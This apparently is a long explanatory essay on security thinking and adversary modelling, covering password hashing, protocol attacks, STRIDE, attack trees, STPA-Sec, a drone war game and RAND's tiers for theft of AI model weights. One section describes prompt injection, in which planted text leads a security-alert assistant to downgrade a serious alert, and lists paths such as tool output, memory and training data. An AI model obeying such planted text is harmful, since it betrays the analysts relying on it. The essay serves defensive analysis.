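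Something similar happened with FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. Researchers test it by "fuzzing", or feeding it millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. Carlini and colleagues report that the same AI model, which reads a program's code, guesses where it might be wrong and runs it to check, found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. The program divides each video frame into numbered slices, and it used one number to mean "no slice". A frame with more than 65,000 slices would reach that number and make the program malfunction, but real video uses only a handful. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), but never with the number that triggers the flaw.

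Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive stories about its model, but FFmpeg's developers have fixed the flaw, so it was real. It was also fairly minor, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily have turned it into a working attack. Human reviewers had missed it too, so understanding a program improves the odds of finding its flaws but doesn't guarantee it.

Yudkowsky adds that the difference comes from something selecting for unusual outcomes instead of reaching them by chance, whether or not the searcher is hostile. He has AI in mind, although people disagree about whether making an AI system safe involves an adversary at all.

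### Blocking an attack and removing an assumption

Yudkowsky's main contribution is to split the security mindset into two parts, a division he acknowledges is his own. The easier part, which he calls "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder part is looking for the assumptions behind the belief that a system is safe, and redesigning the system to rely on fewer of them.

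His example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk and then encrypts it. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so the key must be stored somewhere, and he hides that too. He could then encrypt the key and hide a second key, and so on up to seven. Each step is meant to stop an attack he has imagined, but the computer can still recover every password, so a thief may be able to make it do so.

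The alternative is to store only a one-way hash of each password. A one-way hash is a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes, and typing one into the login page doesn't work because the computer would hash it again. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file, or think of every way in which someone might read it. He should still protect the file as a second line of defence.

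The same contrast appears in very different systems:

| Case | Blocking an imagined attack | Removing an assumption | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password file | Hide the file, encrypt it, hide the key | Store only hashes | Nobody can reverse the hash or guess the passwords |
| Automatic e-mail | Check whether anyone has registered the reply address | Use an address the company owns | The company keeps control of its own address |
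| English reactor | Look for every signal that could freeze the water valve | Add no catalyst until the water is fully on | The water supply holds out |
| AI system that might improve quickly | Have an operator watch it and press "stop" | Make it suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until an operator approves | The system measures its improvement correctly and does suspend itself |

The last row is Yudkowsky's own example. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to gain power fast enough to outrun its operators overnight, he replied that nobody should have to guess the speed, because a good design would be safe at any speed. For the same reason, he prefers a list of permitted methods to a list of forbidden ones. If the system must wait for approval before using a new method, its safety doesn't depend on the operator noticing each dangerous one in time to forbid it.

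The right-hand column is never empty, so "removing" an assumption usually means exchanging it for a better one. Hashing replaces "nobody can read this disk", which depends on the details of one company's computers, with "nobody can reverse this hash", which cryptographers all over the world have tried to refute. That is a good exchange. A designer should still write down the new assumptions and check them, and Yudkowsky suggests how. Each should be a plain statement of fact, without words like "secure" or "enough" that only express what the designer wants. "The password is too hard to guess" might become two statements:

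- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, so that a guesser faces at least 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, equally likely possibilities.
- No attacker can make more than a trillion (10¹²) guesses.

If both are true, an attacker has less than one chance in a thousand of guessing a given password. The second statement needs its own support. Yudkowsky proposes that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, and that the attacker gives up within a month and opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the attacker can make at most about 2.6 million × 300,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10¹¹ guesses, which is under a trillion.

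The one-second rule applies only to guesses made through the login page. A thief who has copied the file of hashes can test guesses on his own computers, and at a billion a second he would get through all 2⁵⁰ in about 13 days. So the bound of a trillion guesses depends on nobody reading the file, which is the assumption that hashing was meant to remove. Designers therefore choose a hash that is slow to compute. If it takes a million times as long, the 13 days become about 36,000 years. An ordinary list of threats might include both "thief reads file" and "thief guesses password", with a safeguard against each, and still miss that a thief who reads the file can avoid the one-second rule.

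### When an assumption can't go

Hashing works because a computer can check a password without storing the password itself. A password manager has to recover the user's passwords to fill them in on other websites, so its designer can't hash them and has to protect a key instead. A designer can remove an assumption only if the system can do its job without the dangerous ability, which here is the ability to recover the passwords.

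Programming languages show the same limit. In C, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for it, and attackers have used this for decades. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, lc, a pseudonymous writer on an AI forum, imagines a conversation about it with the developer of fingerd, a network program that an early internet worm exploited in 1988. The developer promises to be careful and adds a barrier against one form of the attack. lc thinks he should instead have changed the language or the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, so that the error could not occur.

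Many programmers have since moved to languages that prevent this kind of memory error. Yet Carlini and colleagues report one in a program written in such a language. The program runs several virtual computers on one physical machine. It has to control the hardware through raw memory addresses, so some of its code must work without the language's protection. The designers had confined the assumption that programmers make no memory errors to a small part of the program where reviewers can concentrate on it, which is often the best anyone can do.

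The available defenses also depend on who is doing the work and when. The designer of a garage door can choose a remote that never sends the same code twice, but someone who already owns a door with a cheap remote can only add safeguards, such as a padlock. Most people responsible for a system's security can't redesign most of its parts, so they will need lists of threats even if they understand the deeper skill well.

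### Is it only good engineering?

Engineers objected to this from the start. Under Felten's post, a reader named Richard argued that good engineers, scientists and programmers already have the security mindset. He wrote that anyone who works with systems in which many things happen at once knows that, over a few billion events, chance is more devious than any human adversary. Readers of Schneier's essay made similar complaints, and one recommended a book by the engineer Henry Petroski that treats foreseeing failure as central to engineering.

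They are right that Schneier's contrast is unfair to engineers, since safety engineers use fault trees and tables to work out how things fail. But another reader of Felten's post gave an example that Richard's argument doesn't cover. Some file formats mark the start and end of an attachment with the same random string of 32 characters. If the string happened to occur inside the attachment, the program would stop reading too early. The reader put the chance of this at 1 in 2¹⁹², which is consistent with 64 possible values for each character. An engineer can reasonably ignore that chance, since even a few billion events are negligible compared with 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. But suppose the program builds its "random" string from the machine's identity, the time of day and a counter. Somebody who knows these can predict the string and put it in a file, and the chance of failure may rise to 1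 in 100 or higher. The fault is the same in both cases, but the engineer has a reason to fix it only if somebody could predict the string.

Richard answered that he does model failures as if they were deliberate attacks, because it is the best way to make a system reliable. An engineer who does this has the security mindset, whatever he calls it, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how many engineers do. Richard conceded that plenty do it badly. Modeling failures this way is also not always worth the effort. Pat Cahalan, who defended Schneier's distinction in the comments, acknowledged that natural accidents are often orders of magnitude more likely than malice, and that in practice it is often better to listen to the engineer.

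### Lists that only grow

A more serious worry is that the mindset encourages false alarms. lc points out that everyone remembers when an expert dismisses an attack that later happens, but people forget within three years if he warns of one that never comes. Listing everything that could go wrong is therefore safest for his reputation. Warnings also bring security researchers money and attention. And inexperienced attackers tend to underestimate defenders, so they keep inventing attacks that almost work.

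Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but can't show that an arbitrary system is secure. So nobody can refute the claim that a safeguard is necessary. If a salesman tells a garage owner that she needs a guard dog, ten years without a burglary don't prove him wrong, because a burglar may come tomorrow. New information can justify adding safeguards but never dropping one. As a result, Herley argues, mistakes accumulate, and there is no systematic way to decide which measures matter most.

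Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the deeper skill of removing assumptions. If a designer stores only hashes of passwords, all the ways an attacker could read the disk become less urgent, and the designer has less need to rank them. But "you must remove this assumption" is still a claim that something is necessary, and it is no easier to refute than the salesman's claim. Yudkowsky writes that people without the mindset always fail to secure a complex system. If such people built a system and nobody broke it, he could say that no serious adversary had tried.

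Security researchers have a practical remedy, which lc recommends. They give no credit for an attack until somebody has produced a proof of concept (the "POC" in lc's title) that works on at least a toy program. In a second version of the fingerd conversation, the critic has to produce a working attack. It takes him eight weeks, during which he learns that his first idea of the problem was wrong.

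Anthropic's tests show that trying to demonstrate an attack can reveal that a flaw is more or less serious than it seemed. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that they might have dismissed after reading the code, since a standard protection should have made it useless to an attacker. They saw that the protection didn't apply there only after their AI model produced a working attack. In Linux, the model found many flaws that a remote attacker could trigger, but in several thousand scans it never turned one into a successful remote attack, so a list of those flaws would have overstated the danger.

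The Linux result doesn't refute Herley, because a better attacker might succeed where this one failed. Demonstrations are also of limited use for technology that doesn't exist yet. A reviewer of lc's post said that nobody should want a proof of concept for a misaligned superintelligence. He suggested a weaker rule, that people should either demonstrate the problem or admit they are unsure. That seems about right, though it leaves open how much to spend on a danger everybody is unsure about.

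### One strong wall or several

Yudkowsky's contempt for the seven hidden keys may seem to conflict with a standard principle of safety and security, which is to have several layers of defence in case one fails. He compares relying on the keys to an amateur inventing twenty codes and applying them all in turn, trusting that nobody could break all twenty. He says an intern at the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, would break them all in an afternoon.

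Yudkowsky objects to layers that fail together. A thief who has found two of the keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and can then read the other five as well. The safeguards at Bhopal had the same weakness, and were disabled because one round of cost-cutting affected them all. Extra layers can also do harm, since the special code that hides the fourth key may contain the flaw that lets the thief in. But Yudkowsky accepts fallbacks as long as they don't make the system harder to understand. He wants one main defence that the designer expects to hold by itself, with others behind it in case the designer is wrong. On this reading, his view conflicts little with the use of layered defences, although his advice is hard to follow when nobody knows how to build the main defence.

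The evidence from 2026 supports layering defences that make an attack impossible without some further flaw. Carlini and colleagues distinguish these from defences that only make an attack tedious, which they expect to lose much of their value because tedium doesn't stop an AI model and many copies of it can run at once. Linux has defences of the first kind, and they credit its layers with stopping the remote attacks. Those layers didn't stop an attacker who already had an ordinary user's account. In nearly a dozen cases the model combined two to four flaws, each of which got it past a different obstacle, and took complete control of the machine. Anyone relying on such layers therefore has to estimate how many flaws an attacker could find, and how much time and money the attacker would spend combining them.

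## Describing an adversary and the paths open to it

Attackers differ in how many flaws they can find and what resources they will put into combining them. For example, the garage remote with a secret key and a counter is secure against a burglar who listens to its radio signals from the street, but not against a dinner guest who can pick it up from the kitchen table and press the button. Telling the owner that the remote is secure is therefore useful only if we also say against whom.

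A security engineer makes the claim that the remote is secure precise by stating an adversary model, which is a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge, access and resources. In this case, the burglar wants to open the door, knows how the remote works but doesn't have its key, can send and receive signals from the street, and has a laptop and one evening. If the remote withstands him, the owner knows what kind of burglar it can stop. She can also see which changes to the assumptions would change the answer, such as a burglar who can get into the kitchen.

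### Exact assumptions about an enemy

Designers of ciphers usually assume that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. The assumption dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, listed six requirements for military ciphers. In the translation in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the most famous is that the system must "not demand secrecy" and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". Kerckhoffs also wanted the correspondents to be able to change the key whenever they liked. An army that loses a cipher device can issue new keys by the next morning, but it can't quickly replace the device in every unit. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle can still keep the design secret, as long as the system's security doesn't depend on that secrecy.

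Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, were equally exact about access. They studied pairs of people, here Alice and Bob, who exchange messages over a network. Anyone can look up Bob's public key and encrypt a message with it, but only Bob can decrypt the result. The saboteur in their model has three powers:

- He can obtain any message that crosses the network.
- He is a legitimate user, so he can start a conversation with anyone.
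- Other users may start conversations with him.

The adversary in Dolev and Yao's model can also alter messages, replay them and pretend to be somebody else. He can't break the encryption, which they assume is perfect.

These powers are enough to defeat a protocol that looks sound. Suppose B(M) is a message M encrypted so that only Bob can read it. Alice sends B(M), and Bob confirms that he has it by returning A(M), which only Alice can decrypt. Someone who only listens cannot read M. But the saboteur can intercept B(M) and send it to Bob under his own name. Bob then follows the protocol and returns Z(M), which the saboteur can decrypt.

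Alice can prevent this by encrypting her name along with the message, as B(M, Alice). Bob can then check that the name inside matches the sender's, and Dolev and Yao prove that this version is secure against their saboteur. Adding another layer of encryption, as a cautious designer might, makes the protocol insecure. In that version, Alice sends B(B(M), Alice) and Bob returns A(A(M), Bob). The saboteur copies Bob's reply, adds his own name, encrypts the result for Alice and sends it to her as a new message. It has the form she expects, so she removes two layers and returns the contents to him, which gives him A(M). He adds his name to that, encrypts it for Alice again, and this time she returns M. This attack fails with a single layer, because Alice would return Bob's reply still encrypted.

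Because Dolev and Yao state the saboteur's powers exactly, they can give a test for protocols in which users only encrypt and decrypt. Such a protocol is secure if and only if it meets two conditions. Every message must carry at least one layer of encryption for Alice or Bob, and anyone who removes a layer of their own encryption when composing a reply must also apply one. Bob's reply A(M) breaks the second condition. A computer can run this test, but a pass means only that the protocol is secure against this saboteur. Cryptographers have since exploited properties of the real encryption to break a protocol that others had proved secure in a model of this kind.

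Stating an adversary's powers helps only once somebody checks a system against them. In 1978, Needham and Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people confirm each other's identity. Alice sends Bob a random number, he returns it with one of his own, and she returns his. *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how a dishonest user could exploit it. If Alice starts a conversation with him, he can pass her messages on to Bob, get her to decrypt Bob's reply, and convince Bob that he is Alice. If Bob is a bank, he can then order a transfer from Alice's account. The attack depends on Alice choosing to talk to him, a possibility that Dolev and Yao had included in their model of an adversary 12 years earlier. Bob can prevent the attack by including his own name in his reply.

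### Influence without a break-in

An AI system gives ordinary users and outsiders more ways to affect what it does. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that summarises a company's security alerts and recommends how serious each one is. An adversary uses prompt injection, planting instructions in a text that the assistant later retrieves, without stealing a password or breaking into a server. The assistant may then downgrade a serious alert so that no human analyst investigates it.

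Planted text is one of several such paths, and they differ in the access they require and in how soon they take effect.

| Path | Access the adversary needs | When the effect can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The same as any customer | In the same conversation |
| Document or web page | A place to publish text that the system will retrieve | When the system reads it |
| Tool output or description | Control of a tool or service that the system uses | When the system uses the tool |
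| Memory | A way to get a false entry stored, for example through a document | In a later conversation, perhaps weeks afterwards |
| Training data | A way to get material into the dataset before training | After training, perhaps only when a particular trigger occurs |

An adversary model for an AI system should therefore cover every source the system reads from and state how much control the adversary has over each. In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel list eight types of asset, including inputs, outputs, datasets and the model's parameters, and grade what an adversary can do to each. They divide read access into four grades, from reading all of an asset to noticing when the system uses it. They also point out that an adversary's control usually weakens as it passes from one asset to the next. An adversary who can rewrite a tool's description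 at will can only contribute to the model's input, because the input also contains the user's request and other text. He can therefore influence the model's output but not dictate it.

Weak influence can be enough for an adversary who can keep trying. If a planted text works 3% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it works at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. How worrying a 3% success rate is depends on how many attempts the adversary gets, so that number belongs in the adversary model, under resources. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want reports of such tests to include success rates because the same attack may work on one occasion and fail on the next. To separate attacks from ordinary mistakes, they count a failure as a successful attack only if there is a feasible path for the adversary, an explicit threat model, observable behaviour by the AI,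 and harm to something the system is supposed to achieve.

Researchers have concentrated on fast attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and by how long an attack takes to become apparent. Some papers fit more than one category, so there are 144 entries. Only nine concern slow attacks on the outer parts of the system, such as the coordination of several AI agents or the supply of outside tools. None of the standard tests in the survey cover attacks that build up across conversations or lie dormant in the model. Chu did the sorting alone and left out most industry reports, so the exact counts are uncertain, but a moderate error wouldn't change the overall pattern.

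### From a diagram to a list of threats

Threat modelling turns assumptions about an adversary into a list of things to fix. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) summarises it with four questions from Shostack, who led this work at Microsoft: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared twelve methods for answering these questions, including the two described here, STRIDE and attack trees.

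STRIDE comes from Microsoft. The analyst first draws a data flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems involved, the processes, the places that store data, and the flows between them. She then marks the assets and the trust boundaries, which are the lines where data pass between parts that she trusts to different degrees. The name STRIDE is made up of the initials of six categories of threat, which she applies to the diagram. For the assistant that handles security alerts, they might produce this list:

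| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a user or program | A stranger logs in as an analyst |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | An intruder edits the stored alerts |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | An analyst closes an alert and no record shows who did it |
| Information disclosure | Getting hold of private information | A summary reveals one client's data to another |
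| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A flood of false alerts uses up the assistant's capacity |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one shouldn't have | An outsider gets the assistant to run a command for him |

Not every category applies to every element. Processes are open to all six. Flows and stores are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, while people and outside systems can be spoofed or deny what they did. A diagram with two processes, one store, one outside party and six flows therefore gives (2 × 6) + (1 × 3) + (1 × 2) + (6 × 3) = 35 combinations. STRIDE lists more specific threats for each combination.

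The planted text is awkward to classify. Its effect is elevation of privilege, since an outsider gains the use of the assistant's powers, but he does so without impersonating anyone or altering a file. The trust boundary is also hard to draw. Allahbakhsh and colleagues note that a language model receives its instructions, the user's messages and the retrieved documents together, as one body of text. The important boundary therefore lies within a single input, rather than between the web and the company's systems, where an ordinary diagram would put it. An analyst can mark that boundary on a diagram, but the software may not enforce it.

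### Putting prices on the paths

An attack tree shows how an adversary might combine threats, which a list of threats doesn't. It works like a fault tree with the adversary's goal at the top, but the numbers combine differently because the adversary chooses which branch to take, where in a fault tree chance decides. If each step has a price for the attacker, an AND gate costs the sum of its steps, and an OR gate costs as much as its cheapest branch.

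Here is a small tree for a thief who wants to copy an AI model's weights. All the prices are invented.

- **The thief copies the weights** (OR: either of the following)
  - An employee copies them for him: $300,000
  - He copies them remotely (AND: both of the following)
    - He gets into the company's network: $50,000
    - He gets from there to the weights and copies them: $20,000

The cheapest attack is the remote route, which costs $50,000 + $20,000 = $70,000. Suppose the company improves its network so that getting in costs $900,000, 18 times as much as before. The remote route now costs $920,000, but the thief can pay an employee instead, so the cheapest attack costs $300,000, a little over four times the old price. Raising the cost of getting in to $280,000 would have had the same effect. To make the theft any more expensive, the company has to raise the cost of the employee route.

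The prices apply to only one adversary. A rival who already has a friend inside the company may pay far less than $300,000. The result also depends on the tree being complete. If a supplier with access to the weights would sell them for $40,000, the cheapest attack costs $40,000 both before and after the improvement, so the money spent achieves nothing against this thief. Some analysts put probabilities on the branches instead of prices, as *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) does for weapon systems, but a missing branch makes that calculation wrong too.

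### How much the lists leave out

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, measured how many threats analysts miss when they use STRIDE. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers, working in teams, mostly of four, with Microsoft's catalogue of specific threats. Two of the researchers decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then checked each team's report against them, though only one did the checking in the third year.

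On average, the teams overlooked 64% of the threats in the first two years and 69% in the third. Between 19% and 24% of the threats they reported were wrong. In the first two years, finding a correct threat took a team an average of 33 minutes, not counting the time to write it up. Results varied widely among the ten teams in those years. The best found 53 threats and missed two, while the worst found eight and missed 52. Teams that worked longer didn't reliably find more.

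The students found STRIDE fairly easy and didn't realise how many threats they had missed. Those threats were in a catalogue they had been told to use, and Scandariato and colleagues suspect that its length overwhelmed them. The researchers counted only threats in the catalogue, so the true share of missed threats could be even higher.

Professionals might do better than students, though these students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had two hours at most, according to the study. The exercise also did the students some good. In the third year, every team had ignored how users prove who they are before using STRIDE, even though the assignment explicitly asked about it. Afterwards, the teams wrote detailed requirements for it.

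Pooling the results of several teams might reduce omissions. In the two categories with the most omissions, Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that the teams repeatedly missed, so different teams probably missed different threats. If each team missed 64% independently of the others, two teams together would miss 0.64², or 41%, and five would miss about 11%. The gain would be smaller in practice because teams with the same training won't be fully independent. Using more teams would also be expensive. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) notes that this kind of analysis already takes a lot of manual work, although organisations are investing more in it.

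### Starting from losses instead of threats

If analysts can't list all the threats, they could start from losses instead. William Young and Nancy Leveson took this approach in STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA to security that they presented in 2013. The analyst works through the steps of STPA just as she would for accidents. She considers adversaries only in the last step, where the loss scenarios include deliberate causes as well as accidental ones.

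Young and Leveson argue that this order suits what defenders know. A company can name the few losses it can't accept, but it knows little about who might attack, why or how, and it can't list every possible threat. A constraint can also work against causes that nobody thought of. For example, withholding the catalyst until the water is fully on protects the English reactor no matter who or what sends the low-oil signal.

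The reactor example suits the argument because the adversary has to make a controller do something dangerous, whereas a thief who copies a file may not need to. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* argues that the method neglects problems that matter for security but not for safety, such as keeping data confidential, and proposes adding data flows. An analyst using the method can list "loss of sensitive information" among the losses, but a diagram of commands and feedback doesn't naturally show where copies of the data are, which the thief needs to know.

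A defender also cannot guard against every threat. The guest who can reach the remote and the burglar in the street could both open the garage, and the owner needs an adversary model to decide which of them she should pay to keep out. *Technique for Managing STPA Results in Physical Security Applications* (Sandt and Williams, 2022) uses fault trees to help sort STPA's long, unranked output.

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) provides some indirect evidence about the order of work. It compares two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it to the end, and discussed the feasibility of attacks in more detail. Those who left risk to the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early, which may be why the two groups found high-priority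 threats at about the same rate. This favours thinking early about what matters, as in STPA-Sec. It also favours thinking about feasibility, which depends on the adversary, so it doesn't support leaving the adversary until the last step.

A good order doesn't guarantee good work either. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) describe auditing a government-funded STPA project on an important information system. The project had disappointed its sponsor despite a very talented team. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and Young helped create STPA-Sec, so neither had any reason to exaggerate the disappointment.

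### A war game with drones

STPA-Sec has had one small test against people trying to beat it. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) describe this test, a war game at the Software Engineering Institute, in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, presented in March 2026. The system was a swarm of drones guarding a military base. An AI agent directed the drones, another AI model recognised objects in their camera images, and one person supervised the swarm. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A red team, playing the adversary, used a modified version to plan attacks without knowing exactly how the system worked.

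Both teams named the same four losses but put them in a different order.

| Loss | Blue team's order | Red team's order |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | 1 | 3 |
| Damage to equipment or property | 2 | 4 |
| Failure to defend the base | 3 | 2 |
| Leak of sensitive information | 4 | 1 |

A defender who follows Leveson and Thomas's recommendation to rank the results of STPA by how much each loss matters to him could therefore deal last with the loss his adversary most wants to cause. The blue team also missed one hazard on the red team's list, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

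The red team proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the blue team's system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and ten succeeded at least partly. Disguising intruders as friendly soldiers failed because the blue team had planned for the drones to recognise friendly forces by special tags. One successful attack used ambiguous signals to lure a drone away from the real intruders, and the blue team had no defence against it. Most of the attacks didn't target an AI model directly. Testing the models alone would have missed attacks such as jamming radio links, draining batteries and swamping the human supervisor with alerts.

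The 20 relevant attacks are good evidence for Kerckhoffs's principle, because keeping the details of the design secret gave the defenders little protection. The red team inferred which functions any system for this job would need, such as planning a route and avoiding obstacles, and the blue team's design had all of them.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. The blue team used it to anticipate ten of the 21 attacks, but no other blue team tried STRIDE or worked without a method, so we can't tell whether ten is a good score. The red team used nearly the same method, which probably made its attacks easier to anticipate than a real enemy's. The count also omits attacks that neither team thought of. Even if the 21 were a random sample of possible attacks, which they weren't, the share that the blue team failed to anticipate could be anywhere from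 about 30% to 74%.

"Succeeded" also seems to mean that the participants judged an attack would work, not that anyone carried it out on real drones. For one attack, in which intruders wear patterns designed to hide them from the image-recognition model, the verdict was that only practical testing could show whether it would work. Finding such cases may be the most useful result of a war game, because defenders then know where to spend their testing budget. Walsh and colleagues don't estimate what each attack would cost or who could carry it out. Disguising soldiers takes a few uniforms, while disrupting satellite navigation takes special equipment. A commander who can't fix everything at once would want to know which attacks his likely enemies could manage.

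## Grading what an adversary can do

Security engineers grade attacks or attackers to answer questions like the commander's. A full adversary model may take several pages, but a grade gives a designer a short statement of how strong an attacker the system must withstand. A customer can then order a garage remote of a certain grade without having to describe the burglars it should resist.

### Points for an attack

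The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and network equipment. Evaluators look for ways to break the product and score each one for its "attack potential", a measure of how much the attack requires of the attacker. The score is the sum of points for five factors. The values here come from version 3.1 of the evaluators' methodology (2017), and the 2022 edition keeps the same factors.

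| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Skill | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
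| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Knowledge is "restricted" if the manufacturer shares it with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, and "critical" if only a few individuals have it. Access is "easy" if the attacker needs the product for less than a day, and "moderate" if he needs it for less than a month.

Suppose a guest takes the garage remote from the kitchen table to extract its secret key and build a copy. He measures the power the chip draws while it calculates, which can reveal the key. If this takes an expert (6) three weeks (4) and requires chip documents that the manufacturer gives only to its partners (3), a week with the remote (4) and specialised measuring equipment (4), the total is 21.

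A total below 10 means an attacker with Basic potential can carry out the attack. A total from 10 to 13 requires Enhanced-Basic potential, from 14 to 19 Moderate, from 20 to 24 High, and above 24 Beyond High. The guest's attack therefore requires High potential. If the evaluators find no easier attack that works, they can conclude that the remote withstands attackers of Moderate potential.

The grade can fall without any change to the remote. If somebody publishes the chip documents online, the score drops to 18, and the same attack becomes Moderate. Those three points would presumably not count under Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the adversary already knows the design.

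Adding the points also gives very different attacks the same grade. An attack that takes a layman seven months scores 19, and so does one that takes a day but requires experts in several fields (8), bespoke equipment (7) and moderate access (4). A patient hobbyist could manage the first and a well-equipped laboratory the second, but either might be unable to do the other's. A designer can use the score to judge which attack is easiest overall, but not who is likely to try it.

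### An attacker chosen by the authorities

Nuclear security starts with a "design basis threat", a description of the adversaries, both outsiders and insiders, that a nuclear site must be protected against. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance, the state writes this description from what it knows about real threats, and the operator designs the site's protection to match, without having to decide which attackers are plausible.

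The American regulator publishes an outline of its version. For sabotage of a power plant, it includes trained and dedicated attackers who are willing to kill and die. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, may come by land or water and through several entrances at once, and may have help from an insider. The outline also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The regulator keeps the details secret, including the number of attackers. It also stages mock attacks on each plant at least every three years to test whether the guards can cope.

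The threat a plant must defend against has an upper limit, so the operator knows where its responsibility ends. American rules don't require a plant to defend itself against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, because that is the job of the armed forces.

One danger is that the authority will choose an attacker the sites can afford to stop. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, raised this concern in 2006. The regulator had softened parts of its description of the threat after the industry objected, which made it look as if cost had influenced the description. The authority has to consider cost at some point, but it's better to describe the attacker honestly and then say openly which part of the defence it won't require.

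A description of the attacker also has little effect unless somebody enforces it. RAND, an American research organisation, studied regulation in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries for lessons about AI security. It found that a regulatory regime needs leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, checks on compliance, and ways to enforce it. A design basis threat is one of the security requirements, and the mock attacks are a check on compliance.

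### Five tiers for people who steal AI models

AI developers have no design basis threat, but many of them use a scale that RAND published for the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) divides attacks into five operational capacity tiers, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of techniques for building models.

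| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited skill | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own tools, no access to the target |
| OC3: crime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
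| OC3: insiders | Often one | Not stated | Far less than a syndicate | Access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the very best of them | 1,000, years ahead of public expertise | Years | $1 billion | As OC4, with infrastructure and access built up over decades |

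The budgets cover one operation, not everything the attacker owns. For OC4, $10 million spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, hardly more than a salary, so such an operation must depend heavily on tools and access the institution already has.

To turn these tiers into advice, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get closer to the weights, including unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. For each tier, it scored every method from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation was to succeed with it against an average technology company with ordinary protection. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each tier. A countermeasure generally enters at the lowest level whose tier scored above 1 for the method it counters, so the countermeasure to a method that scored 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 would enter at SL3. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three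 lowest tiers and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them. RAND adjusted the final lists in discussion with the experts rather than relying on the scores alone.

The examples of measures below come from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They protect techniques, and they come on top of those that protect weights.

| Level | What the system should do | Examples of measures |
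|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateurs | Basic good practice |
| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic professionals | Good practice across the industry |
| SL3 | Likely stop crime syndicates or insiders | Formal classification of data, separated networks, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading institutions | Isolated and shielded rooms, vetting to government standards |
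| SL5 | Plausibly stop most top-priority operations | The same kinds of measure, more strictly applied |

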